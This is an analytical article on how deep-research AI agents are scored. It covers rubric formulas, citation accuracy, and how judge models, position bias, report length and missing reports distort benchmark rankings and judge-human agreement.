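An invented medical task has four positive criteria, weighted 20, 10, 10 and 10, and two penalties, −10 for an unsupported claim and −50 for harmful guidance. A report that meets the first three positive criteria but makes an unsupported claim gets 40 − 10 = 30 points out of 50, or 60%. If it also gives harmful guidance, its total falls to −20 and it scores 0. The formula changes every negative total to 0, so a far more dangerous report with −400 points would get the same score.

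Zhong and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of criteria that get the desired verdict, regardless of weight. The first version of the invented report passes four of six criteria (67%), and the version with harmful guidance passes three (50%). The pass rate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how much a criterion should count, but dangerous advice lowers it no more than any other fault does. All seven systems in their evaluation had higher pass rates than normalized scores, partly because avoiding a fault counts as a pass but earns no points.

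The top normalized score was 70.5%, for the agent made by Perplexity, which also developed the benchmark. That score depends partly on how hard the developers made the test. They drew the tasks from requests where users had been unhappy with Perplexity's answers, and they sent a set of criteria back for revision if Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on it. About 45% of the tasks went back. *LifeSearch* (2026), a newer benchmark with 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria, also tightens tasks that prove too easy. A score of 70% on such a benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a report contains 70% of what a typical user needs.

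Sharma and colleagues use almost the same formula for their 101 tasks, with weights from −5 to +5, but they add a middle verdict. A criterion that a report partly satisfies counts for half its weight. They also scored the reports without partial credit, treating "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied":

| Agent | With partial credit | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
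| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Without partial credit, every score drops by 6 to 8 points, but the ranking stays the same. The judges agreed with experts less often when partial credit was a third possible verdict, even though it sounds fairer to a report that gives two of three requested figures. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, grades the same benchmark with yes-or-no verdicts only, so comparing its scores with the first column above would underestimate its agents by several points.

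### A different format for each aspect

Wang and colleagues, who developed LiveResearchBench, concluded that no single format could cover everything they wanted to measure, because the aspects of a report differ in granularity. They narrowed down the options in preliminary experiments and then checked the chosen formats against human judgments. The result is a mixture:

| Aspect | Format | How it works |
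|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Checklist | The same ten yes-or-no questions for every report |
| Coverage | Checklist | Yes-or-no questions written for each task |
| Factual and logical consistency | Deductions | The judge lists contradictions, and the score falls with their number |
| Citation association | Deductions | The judge lists claims that lack a suitable citation |
| Depth of analysis | Direct comparison | The judge compares the report with one from a baseline agent |
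| Citation accuracy | Rubric tree | A judge with web access opens the cited pages and classifies the errors |

The question determines which points a report must cover, so experts can list them beforehand. The judge has to look for contradictions sentence by sentence and quote each one, because nobody can predict which ones a report might contain. A single overall rating didn't require the judge to do this.

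Depth is the only aspect that produces a winner. The judge scores both reports out of 5 on each of five qualities, such as causal reasoning and critical evaluation. A report wins if it leads by more than one point out of 25. Otherwise, the two tie. The published figure is the non-tie win rate against a fixed baseline, the open-source agent Open Deep Research.

The rubric tree saves work by grouping claims that cite the same page. The judge checks whether the link opens, then whether the page is about the right subject, and only then whether it supports each claim. If a healthcare report cites an article about technology, the check stops at the second step. The output is a count of dead links, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims, from which a developer can learn more about what to repair than from a percentage.

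### What averages hide

Independent scores often bunch near the top of the scale. In *DeepResearchEval*, the judge scores every report on coverage, insight, instruction following and clarity, plus one to three dimensions that a model invents for the task. Six of the nine agents scored between 9.0 and 9.7 on instruction following, so that dimension barely separated them. The same six ranged from 6.6 to 9.0 on insight. Every agent scored lower on the task-specific dimensions than on any general dimension, which suggests that general criteria such as "follows the instructions" are too easy to satisfy.

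Coarse scoring bands can produce ties between reports that differ. Wang and colleagues use fixed bands to convert the number of contradictions in a report into a score. A report with none gets 100, one or two contradictions give 90, three or four give 80, and so on down to 10 for 18 or more. A second contradiction therefore doesn't change the score, while a third lowers it by ten points, and a report with 18 gets the same score as one with 60. The count also isn't adjusted for length, so a long report has more opportunities to lose points than a short one. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the high consistency scores of Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning to its relatively concise reports.

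Judges also use the same scale differently. When *DeepResearchEval* replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 as the judge, the average for the best agent, Google's, fell from 8.51 to 5.29, almost exactly what Gemini had given the worst agent. Only two neighbouring agents swapped places in the ranking, so the scores were useful for ordering the agents but nearly useless as absolute grades. Readers can't convert one judge's scores to the other's by subtracting a constant, because on clarity Google's agent dropped by 2.7 points and Alibaba's Qwen agent by 5.1.

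DRACO uses yes-or-no criteria, but its scores also shift by up to 27 points when the judge changes. It is safest to keep results from different judges separate. Du and colleagues did this in May 2026, when Google's plan to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro forced them to adopt GPT-5.5 as the RACE judge. They set up a second leaderboard for the new judge. Other groups choose their own replacements. *Dr.Credit* runs RACE with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so two papers that report RACE scores may not be comparable.

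Averaging dimensions creates the most serious problem, because a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another. Three systems that Wang and colleagues tested have nearly the same average:

| System | Presentation | Consistency | Coverage | Citation association | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 71.3 | 64.2 | 85.0 | 30.9 | 62.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search | 81.9 | 67.3 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 62.3 |
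| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 51.9 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 44.9 | 61.6 |

OpenAI's agent covers most of what the user asked for but leaves many claims without a source. Claude's reports are tidy but miss half of the required points. Gemini's reports contradict themselves least but are poorly presented. Someone who needs to trace every figure to a source should choose a different system from someone who wants a broad overview, but the last column doesn't show which system suits either of them.

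Each of the four aspects makes up a quarter of the average, but they don't influence the ranking equally. Across all 17 systems, citation association ranges from 30.9 to 81.4, while consistency ranges only from 57.4 to 76.5, so differences in citation association affect the ranking much more.

Weighting criteria by importance only partly helps. Sharma and colleagues give the most weight to mandatory criteria, which a report must meet to be adequate, and less to optional ones. As they point out, a score of 60% could still mean either that a report has dangerous gaps in the essentials or that it is sound but lacks polish. Publishing the share of mandatory criteria that a report meets would distinguish the two. Asthana and colleagues' consulting study uses a stricter rule, under which a zero on any one criterion reduces the whole score to zero.

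### Citations and facts need their own scores

RACE removes the citations from a report before the judge scores it, so the quality of the sources can't affect the score. Du and colleagues evaluate citations separately with FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). A model extracts each statement that has a citation, removes duplicates and checks the rest against the cited pages.

FACT measures citation accuracy and effective citations. Citation accuracy is the share of a report's cited statements that are supported, averaged over tasks. A report without citations gets 0. Effective citations are the average number of supported statements per report. Suppose an agent writes two reports, one with 10 of 10 cited statements supported and one with 50 of 100. Its citation accuracy is 75%, the average of 100% and 50%, although only 60 of its 110 cited statements are supported. It has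 30 effective citations, the average of 10 and 50.

These numbers have little to do with RACE scores:

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 81.44% | 111.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.67 | 93.68% | 32.48 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.22 | 39.36% | 8.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.48 | 94.04% | 9.78 |

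The two systems in the middle have almost the same RACE score, but one cites pages that nearly always support its statements, while the other cites pages that usually don't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest citation accuracy of the 16 systems evaluated and the lowest RACE score. Citation accuracy alone would also mislead, because a cautious agent can keep it high by citing very little. Google's agent has lower citation accuracy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but supplies more than ten times as many supported statements per report. Its reports also contain roughly 25 statements each that the cited pages don't support.

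LiveResearchBench shows the same gap. Open Deep Research has the highest average of the 17 systems, 73.7, but that average doesn't include citation accuracy. On market-analysis tasks, rubric-tree grading found an average of 91.9 citation errors per report, including 68.4 unsupported claims.

A report with a perfect FACT score can still contain false claims, because the cited page may be wrong and FACT doesn't check statements without a citation. *DeepResearchEval* therefore includes a fact-checking agent that picks out claims about numbers, dates, events and people, cited or not, and searches the web for evidence. It labels each claim right, wrong or unknown. The quality judge doesn't score factual accuracy, and the prompt that generates the task-specific dimensions forbids any that concern facts.

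The quality and factual rankings differ sharply. Manus, a general-purpose agent, came eighth of nine on quality but first on facts, with 82.3% of its claims labelled right. Anthropic's agent came second on quality and eighth on facts, with 60.7%. Its average report had about 6 claims labelled wrong and 16 labelled unknown because the checker couldn't settle them. The labels are uncertain, since they matched those of human experts on only 73% of a small sample. But an analyst who planned to reuse figures from such a report would have about 22 claims to look into, which the quality score of 7.53 doesn't reflect.

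## What besides the quality of a report changes the verdict?

DeepConsult has had the same questions and reference reports since 2025, but the judge has varied. You.com used o3-mini at launch, Li and colleagues and *AgentDisCo* used GPT-4.1, and *VeriTrace* used Gemini 2.5 Pro. *FS-Researcher* doesn't name its DeepConsult judge, and neither does *RhinoInsight* (2025) in its account of its experiments.

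Apart from report quality, the judge affects win rates most, but the order of the reports, their length and how missing reports are handled also matter. Win rates from two of these papers can therefore differ even if the reports are equally good.

### One measurement in four tables

The table from Li and colleagues gives Google's agent a 61.27% win rate, and the agent's whole row appears unchanged in *RhinoInsight*, *FS-Researcher* and *AgentDisCo*. The rows for Anthropic's agent also match, apart from rounding. Four independent tests would be very unlikely to agree this closely, and *AgentDisCo* states that it took these results from earlier papers, so the 61.27% should count as one measurement.

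Copying a row of results saves money and does no harm if the new rows come from the same judge and procedure. *RhinoInsight* reports 68.51% wins for its own agent, seven points more than the copied figure for Google's, but doesn't name the judge, so readers can't tell how much of that lead is due to the agent. The table in *FS-Researcher* mixes even more sources, combining new runs with the copied rows and with results that apparently come from three other systems' own papers.

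GPT-4.1 judged both WebWeaver and the AgentDisCo agent, which makes their results easier to compare. The AgentDisCo agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, won 65.88% of its comparisons, with an average score of 7.06. WebWeaver, running on the older Claude Sonnet 4, won 66.86%, with an average of 6.96. These results are close, but *AgentDisCo* doesn't show this because its DeepConsult table omits WebWeaver.

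### Why WebWeaver has four different win rates

WebWeaver running on Qwen3-235B won 54.74% of its comparisons in the table from Li and colleagues, but *FS-Researcher* lists it at 66.16%. The difference comes from a rerun and, almost certainly, a copying mistake.

WebWeaver's developers later repeated their tests three times, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and averaged the results. The figures changed a good deal:

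| Results | Underlying model | Win % | Tie % | Loss % | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Qwen3-235B | 54.74 | 28.61 | 16.67 | 6.47 |
| Three-run average | Qwen3-235B | 67.69 | 15.94 | 16.37 | 6.90 |
| Three-run average | Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.16 | 12.14 | 21.68 | 6.94 |
| As listed in FS-Researcher | Qwen3-235B | 66.16 | 12.14 | 21.68 | 6.94 |

All four numbers in the last row belong to the Claude version. The DeepResearch Bench table in *FS-Researcher* has the correct Qwen figures, so somebody probably copied the wrong line of the DeepConsult results. The mistake lowers WebWeaver's win rate by only 1.5 points, but its non-tie win rate falls from 0.81 to 0.75. RhinoInsight's is 0.77, so the mistake reverses the order of the two systems on that metric.

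The jump from 54.74% to 67.69% is harder to explain. The judge was nominally the same, and the three later runs had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. Losses hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from ties that turned into wins. Over the same interval, the agent's RACE score on DeepResearch Bench rose only from 50.62 to 50.80, which doesn't suggest that its reports had improved much. A change in the procedure or in the set of completed queries seems at least as likely an explanation, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

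In the first version's results, the Qwen3-235B variant of WebWeaver had the lowest win rate of the three larger variants but the highest non-tie win rate. In the new three-run averages, it leads on both measures, and the gpt-oss-120b variant's win rate falls from 65.31% to 57.18%. A developer who had picked a model from the first table would have had reason to pick a different one from the second.

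*VeriTrace* adds a fourth figure, 75.2%, for WebWeaver running on Qwen3.5-27B with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Both the model and the judge differ from the earlier tests. One way to separate them is to see what happened on DeepResearch Bench when the model changed:

| Agent | RACE, earlier model | RACE, Qwen3.5-27B | DeepConsult wins, earlier model | DeepConsult wins, Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
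| WebWeaver | 50.80 | 50.77 | 67.7% | 75.2% |
| FS-Researcher | 52.51 | 48.03 | 74.9% | 72.8% |
| Enterprise-DR | 50.62 | 49.16 | 71.6% | 64.7% |

(The earlier model is Qwen3-235B for WebWeaver and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the other two.)

No single correction for the change of judge fits all three agents. WebWeaver gained 7.5 points on DeepConsult while its RACE score stayed the same, so the new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could well account for the gain. But if Gemini 2.5 Pro simply rated challengers more favorably, the other two agents should have gained something as well. Enterprise-DR instead lost seven points after a small drop on RACE, and FS-Researcher lost two after a large one.

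The order of the agents also changed, with FS-Researcher ahead of WebWeaver in its own paper and behind it in *VeriTrace*. Here the model is probably a large part of the reason, because the same reversal appears on RACE. The FS-Researcher paper also warns that the design depends on a strong model, since weaker ones tend to stop early or make faulty edits to their notes.

### What happens when the judge changes

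The best way to isolate a judge's influence is to have two judges grade the same stored reports. DRACO reports shifts of up to 27 points from this test. Steel.dev, which maintains AI benchmark leaderboards, says Anthropic similarly found that changing the judge moves scores by 10 to 25 points but preserves the order of the systems.

The order survives only if every system in the table has the same judge. Steel.dev's own DRACO table includes three, with a note on each row. These are some of its figures:

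| System | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 73.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |

Claude Fable 5 scores 6.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 when the same judge grades both, but 15 points lower when different judges grade them. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 18 points higher than Opus 4.6, but a stricter judge for Opus 4.6 could account for most of that gap.

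Claude Opus 4.8 appears twice, with scores 21.6 points apart. The two judges probably read different reports, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, although Steel.dev presents it that way. The higher score comes from Anthropic's own run, at maximum effort and with a budget of about a million tokens. The lower one comes from an evaluation by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The details of a run don't always matter much, though. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 without compaction, the summarizing of earlier work to save space, its score changed by only 0.2 points.

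Yes-or-no criteria can be expected to produce large shifts in scores, because two judges can disagree about every borderline case in the same direction. If a report clearly meets criteria worth 50 points out of 100 and arguably meets criteria worth another 30, a lenient judge gives it 80 and a strict one 50. A report with 40 clear points and 30 borderline ones gets 70 or 40, so it ranks below the first under both judges. But a report with 55 clear points and only 10 borderline ones gets 65 or 55, so it overtakes the first under the strict judge. The order holds as long as the systems have similar shares of borderline material. This was roughly true of the nine commercial agents in *DeepResearchEval*, where the stricter judge only swapped two agents with adjacent ranks.

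In a pairwise comparison, the judge's strictness largely cancels out because it applies to both reports, but the verdict still depends on how big a difference the judge needs before it names a winner. Suppose the difference it sees between an agent's report and the reference report varies across queries along a bell curve, with a mean of 0.5 in the agent's favour and a standard deviation of 1. If the judge declares a tie only when the difference is under 0.1, the agent gets 66% wins, 7% ties and 27% losses. If the threshold is 0.6, the same reports get 46% wins, 40% ties and 14% losses.

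The win rate fell by 20 percentage points without any change in the reports or in what the judge detects in them. The non-tie win rate rose from 70% to 77%, and the half-credit win rate changed least, from 69% to 66%. The half-credit win rate is therefore safer for comparing results from two judges, though it can't correct for judges that apply different criteria.

### When a judge is updated or withdrawn

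Gemini 3 Pro, the judge in the original DRACO evaluation, is no longer available. Nobody can now grade a new system with the same judge or repeat the evaluation to check the published scores. Steel.dev expects more evaluators to adopt Claude Opus 4.6, which would give the benchmark a common judge until Anthropic retires that model.

Du and colleagues faced the same problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro and started a second leaderboard. Maintainers who have stored the reports, not just the scores, can avoid a complete break between old and new results. While the old and new judges are both available, the maintainers can have them grade the same reports and publish the scores side by side, so readers can see how much each system's score changed. Evaluators who use an open-weight judge, which anyone can download and keep, aren't forced to replace it, though they may still want to once better judges exist.

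A judge model can also change while its name stays the same. Companies offer some models both as dated versions, which are meant to stay fixed, and under a general name that may later point to an updated model. Li and colleagues give a version date for GPT-4.1, but *VeriTrace* lists only "gemini-2.5-pro", so anyone repeating its test a few months later might be using a slightly different judge.

Published scores for the same agent change over time, and the cause is often unclear. In the original DeepResearch Bench evaluation, Google's agent scored 48.88 and OpenAI's 46.98. In the official leaderboard figures that *VeriTrace* cites, they scored 49.71 and 46.45, so the gap grew from 1.9 points to 3.3. A revised RACE judge could explain the wider gap, but that judge isn't given the citations, and the number of effective citations in the reports from Google's agent also rose, from 111 to 165.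 Either the reports were new or the model that checks the citations had changed too.

### Judges and contestants from the same company

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate a text higher because the judge or a closely related model wrote it. A high score alone doesn't demonstrate this bias, since a strong model may both write good reports and recognize good ones. The bias is the part of the preference that remains after accounting for quality.

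Its effect on a ranking depends on who wrote the reference report. Let *d* be the quality difference between the agent's report and the reference report, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning), and let *s* be the bonus for text from the judge's own family. Then

log-odds of a win = *d* + (*s* if the agent's model is from the judge's family) − (*s* if the reference report is)

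Suppose an OpenAI model judges reports from two agents, both exactly as good as OpenAI's reference report, and *s* is 0.4. The agent running on a Claude model wins 40% of the time against the reference report. The agent running on an OpenAI model wins 50%, because its bonus cancels the reference report's. If no agent in the table uses an OpenAI model, all of them lose the same amount on the log-odds scale, so their order doesn't change.

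Applied to actual evaluations, this gives:

| Evaluation | Judge | Whom a preference for the judge's own family would help |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConsult, Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's reference reports and WebWeaver running on gpt-oss-120b |
| DeepConsult, VeriTrace | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None of the four agents, since all ran on Qwen |
| DeepResearch Bench, FS-Researcher | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's reference reports and the version running on Gemini |
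| DRACO, Anthropic's tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | Every Claude model |

The comparison in *VeriTrace* is the least exposed to a judge favouring its own company's models, because the systems compared all use the same model, and neither that model nor the reference reports come from the judge's company. Anthropic's DRACO results are also fairly safe for ranking Claude models against one another. The 4.5-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M3 is more doubtful, since a Claude judge might favour the Claude model. Steel.dev points out that these top rows are Anthropic models graded by an Anthropic judge.

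A company's agent may write its reports with another company's model. Perplexity's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so a Claude Opus 4.6 judge would be grading text from the same model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows no sign of giving a large bonus to reports written with Gemini when it is the judge. The FS-Researcher agent had a RACE score of 52.51 when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.76 on GPT-5 and 53.94 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AgentDisCo agent scored 51.44 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.02 on Claude Opus 4.6. These scores rule out a preference strong enough to put Gemini first regardless of quality. The judge could still be adding a point or so to Gemini's scores, because the Claude versions may have deserved a bigger lead.

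To measure the bonus, an evaluator needs two judges and at least one contestant that is related to neither. In this invented example, both judges grade the same reports:

| Agent's model | Google judge | OpenAI judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| Unrelated company | 75 | 60 | 15 |

The Google judge is 15 points more lenient with the unrelated agent in the second row, so only 3 of the 18 points could be self-preference. Steel.dev lists no unrelated system under both judges that would allow the same check on the Claude judge, so the two scores for Claude Opus 4.8 can't be used to tell whether that judge favours Claude.

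*DeepResearchEval* allows a rough version of this calculation. When GPT-5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the clarity score of Google's agent fell only about half as far as that of Alibaba's Qwen agent. If Gemini had been favouring Google's agent, that agent's score should have fallen further than Qwen's. The result goes against the usual suspicion that judges favour agents from their own developer, but the evidence is thin because it covers one dimension and two agents, and GPT-5 may have penalised the style of the Qwen reports.

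The size of the lead determines whether factors other than report quality matter in practice. *AgentDisCo* introduces GALA, a benchmark of 100 everyday questions on subjects such as travel, fashion and hobbies. Gemini 3 Flash drafted the questions from users' browsing histories, Gemini 3 Pro screened them, and people made the final checks. Gemini 3 Flash also weights the dimensions and scores the reports with the RACE method. The reference reports come from the AgentDisCo agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google's models are involved at every stage.

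On this benchmark, ByteDance's agent scored 49.82, Alibaba's 46.69 and OpenAI's 45.88, all below the reference reports' 50. The developers attribute this to their agent's design. The gap for OpenAI's agent is probably too wide for a slight bias to explain, but the gap for ByteDance's is tiny. If the reference report has a weighted total of 8 out of 10, a score of 49.82 means that ByteDance's report got about 7.94. A bias of 0.06 points would be enough to create that gap, and ByteDance's agent was ahead on three of the four dimensions. Regrading the 100 reports with a judge from another company would be a cheap way to test whether bias explains it.

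### What a panel of judges can fix

Using several judges reduces mistakes that they make independently. If each of three judges picks the better report 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Language models learn from much of the same text, however, so their errors are unlikely to be unrelated. If σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the correlation between judges, the error variance for an average of *m* judges is

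σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*)

With a correlation of 0.6, three judges reduce the variance by only 27%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 40%.

Using a panel of judges doesn't remove a bias that all of them share. Zhao and colleagues found that three commercial models, each from a different company, all tended to favor answers that merely displayed citations, so a vote among the three would have favored those answers too.

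A panel dilutes self-preference. With one judge each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a Google agent gets its bonus from only one of the three judges. It still has a smaller advantage over agents running on Alibaba's or Moonshot's models, which get no bonus from any judge. Excluding the Google judge whenever a Google agent is tested would remove that bonus, but different agents would then be scored by panels of different strictness.

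Because judges differ in strictness, a plain average of their scores also depends on which judges are included. The two DRACO scores for Claude Opus 4.8 average 69.6%. Without the Gemini judge, the average would be 80.4%. Evaluators can remove most of this effect by subtracting each judge's mean score over a common set of reports before combining the scores. The result shows how far a system is above or below the average for that set, and it no longer looks like an absolute grade.

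Anthropic grades each DRACO report five times with Claude Opus 4.6. This evens out chance differences between calls, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient, so it isn't a substitute for a panel of different judges.

### What swapping the order leaves behind

Position bias makes a judge's preference harder to detect, even when the evaluator swaps the order of the reports. Suppose a judge that goes by content prefers a new agent's report in 80% of trials. Under You.com's rule of four votes out of six, that agent wins 90% of the time. Now suppose the judge picks whichever report comes first in 40% of trials and goes by content in the rest. The agent gets the vote in 88% of the trials where its report comes first and in 48% of those where it comes second. Its win rate drops to 72%, and its ties rise from 8% to 22%.

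Even with swapping, the stronger agent's lead therefore looks smaller than it is, which favors the weaker agent. The size of this effect depends on the judge. GPT-5.5 reversed its choice in only about 6% of the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, so a current judge may understate the lead much less than in this example.

How the evaluator assigns the order of the reports also matters. *FS-Researcher* describes the order as randomized, which could mean a separate coin toss for each trial instead of You.com's even split. In that case, the same report comes first in at least five of the six trials for about 22% of pairs. An even split exposes a judge that always chooses the first report, because that judge ties on every query. With coin tosses, its results look like those of a judge that picks at random and could be mistaken for a real contest between two equally good agents.

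### Longer reports and more polished ones

Judges may also favour a report for being long, and deep-research agents differ greatly in how much they write. WebWeaver's reports are about 26,000 tokens long, according to Li and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues measured a median of roughly 9,600 in their collection. A longer report may score higher because the judge favours length itself or because the report contains more of what the user asked for.

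An experiment in *FS-Researcher* illustrates how hard these are to separate. The developers let their agent, running on GPT-5, spend 3, 5 or 10 rounds on gathering material for ten DeepResearch Bench questions:

| Rounds | Characters per report | Stored sources | RACE | Comprehensiveness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21,306 | 21.6 | 51.18 | 49.72 | 51.43 |
| 5 | 25,095 | 33.3 | 52.37 | 51.96 | 51.93 |
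| 10 | 29,245 | 38.8 | 53.05 | 52.31 | 51.66 |

From the first row to the last, the reports grew by 37% and the overall score rose by nearly two points. The number of sources also rose by 80%, so better research could explain the whole gain. The readability score is more telling because a simple preference for long texts should have raised it too, and it hardly changed. On one question, about the world's largest insurance companies, readability fell from 59.3 to 54.8 as the report became denser.

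WebWeaver compares two versions of its agent that had the same evidence but wrote differently. One saw only the relevant evidence while writing each section, and the other saw all of it throughout. The section-by-section reports were substantially longer and scored 50.0 on insight and 49.8 on readability, compared with 42.7 and 43.8 for the others. Extra sources can't explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate a bias toward length either, because seeing only the relevant evidence may well make a report both longer and better.

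Evaluators can try to remove the effect of length statistically. In a simple version, they fit a model to all the verdicts,

log-odds of a win = *a* + *b* × (difference in length)

and then report the win rate for a difference of zero. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6 for each doubling of length. An agent whose reports are twice as long as the reference reports has log-odds of 1.0 and wins 73% of the time. At equal length, the model predicts 60%.

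However, *b* includes every reason longer reports win. If the extra pages contain a competitor analysis the user requested, the correction removes credit for it. If an agent always writes twice as much as the reference, there are no equal-length reports to check the 60% against, so the figure depends entirely on the model. For research reports, a length limit in the task is a more direct remedy. All agents then have to choose what to include, and a reader can judge the reports the agents actually wrote.

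Polish seems to have little effect on scores, at least for RACE. FS-Researcher tested this by having its agent rephrase its ten-round reports with less jargon, more examples and smoother transitions, while keeping the main arguments. Readability rose from 51.66 to 51.92 and the overall score from 53.05 to 53.17. With ten questions, changes this small could be chance. The paper leaves this step out of its standard agent because the instructions were written after seeing how the benchmark responded. Other developers may not take that precaution, and an agent tuned to one judge's preferences could gain points that another judge or a human reader would not give it.

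### Reports that are missing from the average

Sometimes an agent doesn't deliver a report, and its score then depends on whether the missing report is left out or counted as zero. Content filters blocked 7 of DRACO's 100 tasks for Claude Fable 5, and its score of 65.3% is the average over the other 93. It would be 60.7% if the blocked tasks counted as zero. In *VeriTrace*, one stripped-down version of the agent finished only 86 of 100 questions within the 90-minute time limit. Its RACE score of 50.52 covers only the finished reports and would be about 43.4 if the missing ones counted as zero. The paper lists the number of finished questions beside the score, so readers can make this calculation.

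The first WebWeaver percentages are consistent with 86 judged queries for the Claude version and 98 for the gpt-oss-120b version, out of DeepConsult's 102. If the agent failed on the remaining queries and each failure counted as a loss, the Claude version's win rate would drop from 66.9% to 56.4% and the gpt-oss-120b version's from 65.3% to 62.7%, which would put the gpt-oss-120b version about six points ahead.

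## How well do LLM judges agree with people about long reports?

A judge can give the same verdict when it is rerun or when the order of the reports is swapped, and still prefer reports that readers find worse. To test for this, researchers have people assess some of the same reports and count how often the judge agrees with them. Published agreement rates for research reports range from under 50% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count as agreement.

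### Ways to count agreement

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which a judge and a person give the same verdict, depends heavily on ties. The automatic evaluator that Wu and colleagues tested disagreed with the annotators on 11 of 80 pairs, so raw agreement was 86%. The annotators had called seven of those 11 pairs ties, and leaving these out raises agreement to 69 of 73, or 95%. The higher figure is correct for pairs where people saw a difference, but it excludes the ties, all of which the evaluator missed.

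Some agreement also happens by chance. Two people who guess at random agree half the time if they must pick a winner, and a third of the time if a tie is an equally likely third verdict. Chance agreement rises further when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a judge compare the same 100 pairs, with no ties allowed:

| | Judge prefers new report | Judge prefers reference report |
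|---|---|---|
| Person prefers new report | 74 | 6 |
| Person prefers reference report | 16 | 4 |

They agree on 78 pairs. But the person chose the new report 80 times and the judge chose it 90 times. If the judge had handed out its 90 and 10 verdicts at random, the two would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judge fills:

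κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With 78% observed agreement and 74% expected by chance, kappa is (0.78 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.15. If the LLM judge and the human rater had both chosen each side 50 times, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 78% would give a kappa of 0.56.

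Raw agreement can overstate how well a judge matches people on benchmarks where one side nearly always wins. The VeriTrace agent won 98% of its DeepConsult comparisons on completeness. If a reader also preferred its reports 98% of the time, a judge that picked them every time without reading would agree with that reader on 98% of queries but have a kappa of 0, meaning no agreement beyond chance.

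Researchers use rank correlation to measure agreement on scores and rankings. Kendall's version counts the pairs of reports that the judge and the person put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Four reports make six pairs, so a judge that gets one pair the wrong way round scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. Spearman's version is based on how far each report moves between the two rankings, so it penalizes a report's drop from first to last more heavily than a swap of neighbours.

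### Eight judges on long texts

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests with LongJudgeBench, a collection of 1,966 long texts that people have already assessed. The texts average about 9,250 tokens and come from six datasets, two of which contain deep-research reports.

One dataset contains 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench, where three experts scored each report from 0 to 100 on four dimensions. The other, RealDeepResearch, has 640 reports on 40 tasks in fields ranging from law to mechanical engineering. Chen and colleagues wrote four prompts for each task, including one meant to induce bias through superficial signs of authority and hidden logical flaws. Two annotators scored every report from 0 to 10 on logical structure, presentation and freedom from bias, and a third settled large disagreements. The annotators didn't systematically check the facts.

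The remaining datasets are surveys of computer-science research, pairs of creative texts, long reasoning that ends in a right or wrong answer, and AI-written medical reviews. Two experts ranked the surveys on structure and content, and eight graduate students compared the medical reviews for insight.

The eight judges were Qwen3-32B with and without an extended reasoning mode, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Each worked with a plain prompt, with grading criteria, with reference material such as an expert's report or the correct answer, and with both. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference matched people's exactly, ties included. (For the reasoning texts, it is the share of correct right-or-wrong verdicts.) Averaged over the eight judges, the results were:

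| Task | Plain prompt | Criteria | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench reports | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch reports | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| Right or wrong answer | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
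| Medical reviews, insight | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

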